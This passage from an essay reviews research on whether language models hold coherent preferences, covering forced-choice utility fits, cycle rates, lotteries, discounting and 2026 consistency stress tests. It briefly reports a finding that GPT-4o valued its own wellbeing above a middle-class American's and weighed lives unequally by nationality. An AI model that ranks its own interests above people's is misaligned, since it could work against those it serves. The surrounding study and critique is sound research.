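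P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 1 and the horse a mean of 0. If both have a variance of 1, the formula gives Φ(1/√2), so the agent chooses the kayak about 76 per cent of the time. If both variances fall to 0.25, it chooses the kayak about 92 per cent of the time. The agent ranks the kayak above the horse in both cases, but it is more decisive in the second.

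Like the Bradley–Terry model, this one can't represent a cycle among an agent's more likely choices. If a language model's choices did form cycles, the fitted utilities would predict them badly. The researchers tested the predictions on randomly chosen pairs they had left out of the fitting.

For the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Mazeika and colleagues added a comparison with a program that answers every question at random.

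| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (how lopsided the 20 answers are) | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| New choices that the fitted utilities predict correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Triples of outcomes that form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |

The first row makes more sense given that its scale effectively starts at about 59 per cent. Twenty fair tosses seldom split evenly, and the more common side gets about 59 per cent of them on average. The last row is harder to explain. The paper gives cycle rates as logarithms, and the one for random answers converts to about 33 per cent, when coin tosses should give 25. The absolute rates may therefore be only rough. The paper's text also puts the largest models' cycle rate below 1 per cent, lower than the figure for GPT-4o.

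The trend across models is clearer than the individual figures. The researchers plotted each result against the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which they used as a measure of scale. Models with higher scores tended to be more confident (correlation 0.87), make more predictable choices (0.76) and produce fewer cycles (−0.79, with the cycle rate on a logarithmic scale).

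### What a falling cycle rate means

A low cycle rate could come from having better-ordered preferences or from expressing the same preferences more firmly. Consider an agent that ranks A over B over C but sometimes picks the worse option. It picks the better one with probability 0.9 when comparing A with B or B with C, and 0.95 when comparing A with C, which are further apart in its ranking. It can produce a cycle by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, or by making the opposite choice in all three comparisons.

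- It chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0405.
- It chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0095.

Together these give a cycle rate of 5 per cent, even though the agent's underlying ranking contains no cycle. If the agent picks the better option with the same probability p in all three pairs, the cycle rate simplifies to p(1 − p), which is 24 per cent when p is 0.6, 9 per cent when p is 0.9, and about 1 per cent when p is 0.99. The rate can therefore fall from chance almost to zero without any change in the ranking.

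Firm choices aren't necessarily coherent, though. An agent could toss a coin once for each pair of outcomes and always repeat that answer. It would be perfectly confident, but a quarter of its triples would still be cycles, and no utility function would predict its choices on new pairs. GPT-4o's low cycle rate therefore shows that its choices follow an order. It is unclear whether weaker models lack an order or have one that noise obscures. A small model that usually answers "A" because it handles the format badly will come out near 50 per cent on most pairs, even if it would show a preference in a format it handled better.

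The predictive accuracy of the utilities is ambiguous in the same way. If a model is evenly divided on a fifth of the pairs, no utility function can predict its choices on those pairs better than chance, so even a perfect ranking would predict only about 90 per cent of all choices. As evenly divided pairs become rarer, accuracy will rise even if the ranking stays the same.

One way to separate the two would be to compare each model's cycle rate with the rate a single ranking would produce at the same confidence. For GPT-4o, a uniform confidence of 90.3 per cent would give cycles in almost 9 per cent of triples. Its actual rate is lower, probably because its confidence is uneven. A triple with two firm choices and one near-even choice can't produce a cycle if the firm choices follow the ranking. Noise around one ranking could easily account for all of GPT-4o's cycles. The same calculation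 for the small models would show how much of the trend is due to structure.

These results don't help us choose between the three explanations of coherence, because all three predict that better models will have fewer cycles and more predictable choices.

### Are the close calls indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete. Because the prompt forces a choice, they have to interpret the answers a model gives when it has no clear favourite. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. With $10,000 on offer it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when it was unsure. The researchers interpret these habits as a learned way of expressing indifference, and they found that averaging over the two orders made utilities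 fit much better across a wide range of models.

The improvement in fit is good evidence that the letter carries no information about the outcomes, but it doesn't establish indifference. An agent with no view on how to rank a car against $3,000 would also have to answer arbitrarily, and averaging would produce the same even split. A small bonus could help distinguish indifference from a missing preference, but an increase from $3,000 to $10,000 is far too large for that. The survey therefore provides little evidence of completeness beyond what the forced-choice format imposes.

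### Lotteries, means and ends

The researchers also tested whether the models' utilities behave like those of an expected utility maximizer. They had models compare ordinary outcomes with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and used these choices to estimate a utility for each lottery. They then compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its prizes. If $100 has a utility of 0.5 and nothing has a utility of −0.5, the lottery should have a utility of 0. The average gap shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. It also shrank, though less regularly (−0.68), for events whose probabilities the model had to judge. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be an average over the possible Democratic winners.

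This test requires more than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does. The theorem derives the distances between utilities from choices among gambles, whereas the Thurstonian model estimates them from how consistently an agent picks one outcome over another. The two methods can disagree, because a perfect maximizer that never wavered would reveal only the order of its preferences in simple choices, and a Thurstonian fit could space its utilities wrongly. The growing agreement between them is therefore a finding about the language models.

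The cause is less clear. An agent trained to get good results under uncertainty should value lotteries this way, and so should a model that had learned the economist's rule as a norm. But people also write about an even chance of a prize as better than nothing and worse than the prize, and a model that had absorbed this would put the lottery in roughly the right place. The models' answers to Allais's lotteries would help separate these explanations, because people's usual choices there conflict with the theory.

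A second test checked whether models value means according to the ends they lead to. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70 per cent chance of promotion and a 30 per cent chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20 and 80 per cent. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The utilities of more capable models tended to fit this pattern more closely, with a correlation of −0.56 between MMLU score and error.

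The researchers also ran a control with unrealistic probabilities, in which hard work made promotion less likely. The errors were much larger and didn't shrink with scale, so the method doesn't find means and ends in just any set of numbers. The by-product explanation also predicts this result, because people already speak well of hard work in a world where it is usually rewarded. Researchers could test whether a model values hard work for its results by telling the model that Bob's firm promotes lazy people and checking whether its preference reverses.

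The third test replaced the two-option format with open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The researchers separately estimated the model's utility for saving each painting and counted how often it chose the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. With many paintings to choose from, that is far above chance, and it shows that the utilities aren't an artefact of answering "A" or "B".

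Mazeika and colleagues call this utility maximization, a stronger claim than their result supports. The model's choice had no effect on any painting, and the model had every reason to treat the question as conversation. If most writers on the museum praise the same Titian, a model that follows them will name it when answering freely and also choose it in paired comparisons. In an online discussion of the paper, Mazeika answered this objection by saying that what a language model says is effectively what it does. That is true of a model that only answers questions, but it is less persuasive for one that can also spend money or run software, because a quiz answer and an action with consequences are different outputs in different contexts.

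### Impatience like ours

The researchers treat one of their results as a side issue, but it bears directly on where coherence comes from. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and some multiple of it one to sixty months later, and worked out how steeply each model discounted future money. The standard rational pattern is exponential discounting, in which each month of waiting cuts the value by the same fraction. People's choices usually fit a hyperbolic curve better. It falls steeply at first and then flattens, so that a sum n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its face value for some constant k.

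Hyperbolic discounters change their minds as time passes. With a discount rate k of 0.2 per month, $1,100 in a month is worth about $917 now, so the agent takes $1,000 today instead. If both payments are a year further off, the $1,100 is worth about $306 now and the $1,000 about $294, so the agent would rather wait for the $1,100. A year later it will want to switch to the $1,000, and may pay to do so. An exponential discounter never reverses its choice like this.

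GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. More capable models fit the hyperbolic curve better (the correlation between MMLU score and fit error was −0.58), but they did not fit the exponential curve any better. The researchers excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

Capable models moved towards the hyperbolic discounting common in humans rather than the exponential discounting that textbooks recommend. This favours the by-product explanation, since we might expect a move towards the exponential pattern if outcome pressure or a norm of rationality were the main influence. The evidence isn't decisive, because some economists defend hyperbolic discounting as a sensible response to uncertainty about whether a payment will arrive.

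### Why do different models want the same things?

More capable models also had more similar utilities, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of lists, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The spread in utilities among models with similar MMLU scores also shrank as scores rose (correlation −0.98).

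A drop in noise alone would produce some of this. Suppose two models have identical underlying utilities, but the survey measures each with independent random error. If the error has the same variance as the utilities, the two sets of measured utilities will have a correlation of only 0.5. If the error variance falls to a tenth of that, the correlation will rise to 0.91, although neither model's preferences have changed. But the models could only end up so alike if their underlying preferences were similar.

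The researchers guess that overlapping pretraining data drives the convergence. They accept that one could call this training data bias, but argue that it matters more than ordinary bias because utilities have more structure and can guide action. That argument is about the effects of the convergence, and their guess about its cause remains close to the by-product explanation.

The other two explanations account less well for convergence. A norm of consistency requires a speaker's rankings to be coherent, but it doesn't determine whether horses rank above kayaks, so two models that had learned only the norm could be equally coherent and have entirely different preferences. Pressure to reach outcomes might make models agree about things that are useful for many goals, such as money, but it is hard to see how it would make them agree about the value of a new species in the Amazon. Similar post-training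 could contribute to convergence, however, since developers mostly want the same kind of helpful and inoffensive assistant. A survey of chat models can't separate the effect of post-training from that of pretraining.

When the researchers told a model to answer as a particular politician, its utilities changed to fit that politician. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The by-product explanation predicts this result. But the experiment doesn't test for a learned norm, because the researchers didn't choose the politicians for differences in how careful they are.

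In the other experiment, the researchers tried to replace a model's utilities. They used a large model to simulate panels of six American citizens, with profiles drawn from census data, and recorded how each panel would vote on thousands of comparisons. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the same answers. Its agreement with the panels' majority votes on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. When it answered in free text, it still named its highest-utility option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent.

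Imitating simulated citizens' answers was therefore enough to give the model a new set of preferences that extended to questions it hadn't seen. Nobody rewarded it for reaching an outcome or corrected it for being inconsistent. Before this training, the model already agreed with the simulated public on nearly three comparisons in four. Because a larger model simulated the citizens, this is agreement with that model's picture of public opinion, which may be tidier than real public opinion.

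### A scale inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave a model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that outcome's mean utility and variance. With Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the probe predicted choices little better than chance. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it predicted them almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the model's answers.

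Before the model sees an alternative, its activations already contain information about how an outcome will fare against others. This is the best evidence that something like a single scale exists before any comparison. The simpler explanation, that the model improvises an answer to each pair, would not predict that information to be there.

The scale that the probe finds could measure how much the model wants an outcome or how good most people think the outcome is, and the two will be nearly impossible to tell apart if the model's answers follow common opinion. Probes for many kinds of information also tend to work better on larger models, so researchers need to compare the improvement with that of probes for other properties. Finding information in activations doesn't show that the model uses it to choose. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the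 choices change.

### From a good fit to values

Suppose we ask a model thousands of times which of two cities has more people, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 cities. Its answers will be almost perfectly transitive, and a utility function will predict them, with fitted utilities that roughly match the model's population estimates. Better models will produce fewer cycles because their estimates are more accurate, and their answers will agree because the facts are the same for all of them. A probe will find something like population in the activations. If we ask in free text for the largest city in Japan, the model will name the Japanese city with the highest fitted utility. These results would not be good evidence that the model wants cities to be big.

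The survey's prompt instead asks what the model would prefer, but a model can treat that as a question with a generally accepted answer, like a question about population. Transitivity and good fit show that the answers come from some stable scale. To call that scale a set of values, we need evidence that it governs what the model does when it isn't asked to rank things.

Mazeika and colleagues defend a less demanding notion of value. The conference version describes utilities as "a coordinate system for whatever values an agent happens to hold", which lets researchers test whether any consistent ordering explains a model's answers. The claim that models have values in this sense is modest and well supported, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger statement that utility maximization shapes AI outputs.

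Another objection is that utility functions are so easy to fit that a good fit means little. This has some force when the choices are few or the observer can redescribe them freely. Random answers about three options usually avoid a cycle, but the chance of this drops quickly as options are added. For ten options it is about one in ten million, and the survey has 500. Mazeika and colleagues make the same point, and their random baseline supports it. Utilities fitted to random answers predicted new choices no better than a coin. Fitting choices one already has can be easy, but predicting new ones is a harder test, and the utilities fitted to the survey's actual answers predicted 92 per cent of them.

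The choice of outcomes does make the models look more coherent. A random pair from the list is often as lopsided as a kayak and an asteroid strike, or $10 and $500,000. Almost any writer would rank such pairs the same way, so random triples will rarely cycle. A list limited to matters on which thoughtful people disagree would be a harder test and would also help separate the by-product explanation from the others. Knowing how often people produce cycles on the same 500 outcomes would also be useful.

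### What did the models think the question meant?

The paper's most widely discussed result was about the value of lives. For each country, the researchers estimated the utility of saving N of its people from terminal illness and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b. They could then compute an exchange rate between two countries by finding the numbers of lives that gave equal utility. They reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

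Early readers objected that a few thousand one-letter answers are weak evidence for this conclusion. It sounds like a prediction that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person when advising a general, or tolerate ten times as many workplace deaths in an American factory as in a Japanese one. Nobody had tested either prediction. A person given such a question might reject its premise, pick a letter only because the instructions require one, and behave quite differently if lives depended on the answer.

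The logarithm adds to the problem because it can turn small differences in utility into large ratios. If a is 0.2 for both countries, a gap of 0.46 between the curves is enough to produce an exchange rate of ten to one. If each utility also has a standard deviation of 0.7, the same gap means that the model would save one Japanese person over one American about 68 per cent of the time. That bias matters, but it is much weaker than a settled willingness to let ten people die to save one.

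Mazeika replied that forced choice is a standard method in economics, that random choice models represent indifference correctly, and that the logarithmic curves fitted the data very well. He also argued that hypothetical preferences matter in themselves, since we worry when someone says they hate the people of some country even if they haven't hurt anyone. This is a fair answer to the objection that the survey measures nothing, but it doesn't show that the ratio predicts how a model will behave.

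A more specific criticism was that the phrase about "observations" might lead a model to choose which of two pieces of news it would rather hear. News that people have survived an illness also tells us something about how common the illness is. If we hear that a thousand Americans have recovered from malaria, we also learn that there has been an outbreak. Malaria is already common in Nigeria, so the same news from there is simply good. Someone could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without thinking that American lives matter less.

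One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with a prompt stating that saving one group meant the other would die. The gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller. Mazeika answered that the original prompts deliberately asked about states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, so a prompt that changes those states should be expected to change the utilities. That answer is consistent, but it means the original figures don't measure the value of a life on its own. The conference version of the paper also acknowledges that utilities from different models aren't perfectly comparable, because a model that believes cancer has already been cured may give little weight to news of a cure.

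Other changes to the prompt made much less difference. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave similar utilities across seven languages, with typos in the question, with different option labels, and after long stretches of unrelated software work. The ranking of outcomes seems fairly robust to how the question is presented and more sensitive to how the model interprets it. Mazeika agreed in the discussion that the models have no single utility function, since the utilities also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. The survey found orderly answers under one reading of one question, and later tests that vary the question more have found less order.

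## Stress tests of preference orderings

Mazeika and colleagues used a fixed list of outcomes, averaged each model's answers over the two orders of presentation, and treated the remaining inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. Several experiments from 2026 changed one or more of these conditions. Most found less consistent preferences than the original survey, although part of the difference comes from how the researchers scored consistency.

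### Making an option better

Someone who prefers a kayak to a horse should also prefer a better kayak to the same horse. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models on this principle. If a model prefers the better kayak to the ordinary one, the ordinary kayak to the horse, and the horse to the better kayak, its preferences form a cycle.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show one ladder in full. Its middle step is a person being happy for ten minutes. On the lowest step the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and on the highest they are happier than they have ever been and can't help laughing, crying or smiling. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders in three ways, including by sorting the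 shuffled steps into order. The experiment used the 100 that passed all three checks.

Each model compared every step with the same 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. It made each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. This gives one curve of seven win rates for each pairing of ladder and alternative, or 3,000 curves per model. If a model's preferences are coherent, the win rate should never fall as the happiness becomes more intense.

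When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average, but only 59.5 per cent of their curves never fell. That share ranged from 10.1 per cent for a base model to 80.1 per cent for Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode. In one failure, GLM-4.5 became less likely to choose the person's happiness over the alligator when the happiness rose from the best of their life to an even higher level.

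Scores didn't rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Reasoning raised all three scores, but the middle version still did best. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, but they didn't test this.

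The gap between 97.3 and 59.5 per cent looks larger than it is because the second figure comes from a stricter test. The first counts single comparisons, mostly between steps that aren't neighbours. The second counts curves in which none of the six moves up the ladder lowers the win rate. If each move had an independent 92 per cent chance of not lowering it, only 0.92⁶, or about 61 per cent, of curves would pass. A single answer can make a curve fail, for example when a model chooses the ladder option 10 times out of 20 on one step and 9 times on the next.

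A fall in the win rate also needn't produce a cycle. Suppose a model chooses happiness over the alligator 18 times out of 20 on the fifth step and 16 times on the sixth. It still usually chooses happiness on both steps, so its majority choices contain no cycle. They would contain one only if the win rate fell from above half to below it. Ajayi and colleagues describe falling curves as preference cycles, but the share of failing curves is higher than the share with this kind of cycle unless every fall crossed the halfway mark.

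### Flat curves also pass

The rule allows the win rate to stay the same from one step to the next. A model that always saves the alligator, however happy the person would be, has a win rate of zero throughout and passes, and this could be a sincere preference. But a model that ignores both options and always answers "A" also passes. Each option comes first in half the trials, so this model's win rate is 50 per cent on every step of every ladder, and its score is 100 per cent. A model that tossed a coin on every trial would pass only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A model can therefore score highly by answering steadily, whether or not its answers depend on the options.

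This matters for the top of the ranking, where Ajayi and colleagues observe that Opus 4.6's average curves are "notably flat". They also tested whether the win rate rises with the step by more than chance would explain. Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode showed such a rise in only 58.0 per cent of its curves, the lowest figure among the 16 model configurations. The smallest GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which did badly on the main measure, showed one in 86.1 per cent. The two scores correlate at about −0.54 across all 16 configurations, so the models whose curves fell least often also tended to respond least to improvements. A better test would require the win rate to rise, and would use alternatives close in value to the middle of the ladder, where the win rate has room to move.

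Some of the ladders may also be flawed. GPT-5.5 checked, among other things, whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed, and the researchers kept another 115 with inconclusive results as candidates. Some falls may therefore occur where a model reasonably detects more than one difference between neighbouring steps.

For an average of 95.1 per cent of ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices that the researchers had held back, so the models were not answering at random. The experiment shows that models respond to how good an option is, but unevenly when they compare it with something of a different kind.

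### What one noisy ranking can produce

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single ranking with noise could explain a model's inconsistencies. Suppose each option has a fixed score, and on each occasion the model adds random noise to both scores and picks the higher total. If the noise follows the same distribution for every option, the model's choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores. When A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps. The model should therefore choose A over C at least as reliably as it chooses A over B or B over C. Writing p(A, B) for the probability of choosing A over B:

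if p(A, B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B, C) ≥ 1/2, then p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C)).

This condition is strong stochastic transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that p(A, C) be at least 1/2. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that this is ordinary transitivity applied to the option an agent chooses more often in each pair. An agent that chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent and A over C 60 per cent meets the weak condition but not the strong one, which would require it to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

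Chawla and colleagues asked seven open models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each question covered 50 items. The researchers measured the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity and simulated how large that shortfall would be if the answers came from one ranking with uniform noise.

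The actual shortfall was larger for nearly every model and question, and holding the wording and the order of the options fixed didn't remove the excess. The excess ranged from about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the sacrifice question to 0.02 of a point for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

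Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain these choices. Their test supports a narrower conclusion because it assumes that every option is equally noisy. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A and B each have a variance of 0.5, but C has a variance of 8.5, perhaps because its description is vague. The Thurstonian formula then gives:

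- A over B: Φ(1/√1), or 84 per cent
- B over C: Φ(1/√9), or 63 per cent
- A over C: Φ(2/√9), or 75 per cent

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 84 per cent. This agent violates that condition, yet it has a single ranking and its more frequent choices contain no cycle. Only violations of weak stochastic transitivity would be evidence against the model used in the original survey. Chawla and colleagues give examples of these, but their main statistic doesn't separate them from violations of the strong condition alone.

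### Several consistent rankings can produce a cycle

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several rankings, each consistent, and uses different ones on different occasions. Condorcet showed that consistent rankings can combine into a cycle, as they did for the three equal groups of raters in the earlier voting example. A single model can produce the same cycle by using each group's ranking a third of the time. Two thirds of the time it will choose A over B, and it will choose B over C and C over A equally often, although every answer comes from a consistent ranking.

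A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle with equal steps only if the model makes each choice at most two-thirds of the time. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. If a model made each of these choices 80 per cent of the time, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of consistent rankings could explain it.

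The researchers turned this idea into a model of choice probabilities:

p(i, j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · exp(θᵢₖ) / (exp(θᵢₖ) + exp(θⱼₖ)) ].

For each answer, the language model draws ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then picks at random, which allows for questions it tends to avoid. Otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, using that ranking's scores θ.

Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five rankings and summarized the weights πₖ as an effective number of rankings. This number is 1 if a model always uses the same ranking and 2 if it uses two equally often. Human answers to the sacrifice question split among three rankings with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which gives an effective number of 2.57.

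| | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
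| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The fitting procedure didn't converge properly for the figures marked with an asterisk. Figures close to five are also doubtful, because five was the maximum and the method became less accurate there in simulations.

The mixture usually predicted left-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking. It helped most on the sacrifice and half-life questions and made little or no difference on jokes and city populations.

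If Goldstein's argument is right, a model that has learned from writers who disagree should show a mixture of rankings. But we can't tell from the choice probabilities alone whether disagreement is the cause. Economists studying demand use such a probability for the share of a population that prefers one option, while psychologists use it for the variability of one person's choices (He and Natenzon, 2023, *Moderate Utility*).

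### Plural values or confused facts?

Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts" and treat its rankings on value-laden questions as competing systems of value. This reading is plausible for the human answers about whom to sacrifice, where the most common ranking protects children and pregnant women and the second protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, which resembles the first human ranking (correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B has two rankings that match neither human ranking, and one of them spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

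The results on factual questions are a reason for caution about treating multiple rankings as evidence of competing values. The question of which of two cities is bigger has a right answer that does not depend on values. Yet four of the seven models needed at least two rankings for city populations, and four needed about two or more for half-lives. Averaged over the models, the effective number of rankings was 2.3 for populations and 2.4 for half-lives, compared with 2.0 for jokes, which are a matter of taste. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one.

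Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual rankings to persistent confusion about particular items. But the same kind of confusion could also produce several rankings on moral questions. To show that a model has plural values, researchers would need evidence that each ranking follows a recognizable principle and predicts the model's choices in new dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for independent evidence in the model's written reasoning or its activations.

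A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the sacrifice question and both factual questions, but those answers still violated strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulations did. Unequal noise could explain this. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish multiple rankings from noise that affects several items together.

### When the order of presentation changes the ranking

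Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, treated the two orders of presentation separately. They asked five models which of two short scenes was morally worse, for example a boy throwing rocks at cows or a retired general saying in public that he would never buy an American product. In each scene, someone violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical wellbeing.

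The researchers arranged the scenes in six groups of seven, from most to least severe. Each group contains 21 pairs, and the six groups, five models and two orders of presentation gave 60 sets of choices. The models answered without reasoning first. The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of sampling answers, so chance variation between samples couldn't affect the results.

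They applied three standards to each set:

- The weak utility model requires one ranking that the model follows with a probability of at least 50 per cent on every pair. 36 of the 60 sets met it.
- The high certainty model raises the requirement to 90 per cent. Eight sets met it.
- The general random utility model requires that some mixture of consistent rankings reproduce all 21 probabilities. Thirteen sets met it.

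A pass rate of 36 in 60 is far above chance. There are 2,097,152 ways to pick a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24 per cent, are transitive. A model that picked winners at random would probably not pass once in 60 sets. The passes were unevenly spread across models. GPT-5.2 met the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and DeepSeek V3.2 in 9.

The rankings were much less stable than this pass rate suggests. For each model and group of scenes, Wasson and colleagues compared the results from the two orders of presentation. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the scenes changed the ranking or the triples that violated transitivity. In eight cases, it changed whether the choices fitted any ranking. With one group of scenes, Grok 4.1 Fast treated physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least serious in the other. Human moral judgments also shift with presentation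 order, but a ranking that nearly reverses when the scenes are swapped is weak evidence of which principles a model considers more important.

The low pass rate for mixtures seems to conflict with Chawla and colleagues' explanation. Their formula describes a special case of the mixtures that Wasson and colleagues tested, so it can't exactly fit any set that failed. Suppose a model always chooses A over B and B over C but is evenly split between A and C. These choices meet the weak standard, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. Every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, which rules out the even split.

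Chawla and colleagues, though, pooled answers over wordings and orders to test whether several rankings predict choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues looked for an exact fit within a single order. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the weak standard and the mixture standard. In all four averages, physical harm ranked as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fitted a mixture even though none of its individual sets did.

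A small example shows how averaging can hide a cycle.

| Choice | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| B over C | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| C over A | 60% | 10% | 35% |

In the first order, the model's choices form a cycle whose probabilities add up to 2.4. No mixture of consistent rankings could produce this cycle, because the probabilities would then add up to at most 2. The averages clearly rank A over B over C. Averaging can also create a cycle from two consistent rankings, so it doesn't always make a model look more coherent.

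Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders of the options before counting cycles. Averaging is reasonable if position bias only obscures an underlying preference. But someone who asks the model once presents the options in a single order, and the survey's low cycle rate doesn't guarantee that choices made in one order are consistent.

### Orderly choices between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found much more consistent choices. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, describing each by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return may vary. One portfolio might offer 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. As in the moral test, the models answered without reasoning.

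The researchers checked whether a model that preferred one portfolio to a second, and the second to a third, also preferred the first to the third. Eleven of the models did so in 95.7 to 100 per cent of such cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7 per cent. Every model also preferred a portfolio whenever it had both a higher return and a lower risk than the alternative.

A simple formula accounted for most of the choices. If μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation, its utility is

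V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Suppose the choice is between a 5 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10 and a 12 per cent return with a standard deviation of 30. With a β of 0.004, the estimate for Gemma 4 31B, the utilities are 4.5 and about 7.8, so the riskier portfolio wins. With Ministral 3 8B's β of 0.011, they are about 3.6 and 0.5, so the safer one does. Two models can therefore both be coherent and still give different investment advice.

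However, these choices showed position bias. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, several models put almost all of their probability on one label. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on an index where 1 means no favouritism. The researchers averaged out this bias before testing transitivity. They consider it harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the investor gets the same thing either way, but it could decide a choice between portfolios that are merely close.

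The models also reacted to options that should have made no difference. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the first two. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, a separate condition from the independence condition in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, requires the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other to stay the same. On an index where 1 means no change, the models' averages ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. For a single comparison, 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 means they changed by about 17 per cent. The models usually kept the same order of preference, so the change matters most when the original choice was close.

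Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the choice odds implied by a chosen β. When the target β was 0.0045, the model's choices on new menus implied a β of 0.00456. Its score on identical portfolios rose from 0.836 to 0.987, while its transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958. Training the model to match target choices was enough to give it new preferences, as in Mazeika and colleagues' training on simulated citizens.

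### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study counts as a pass.

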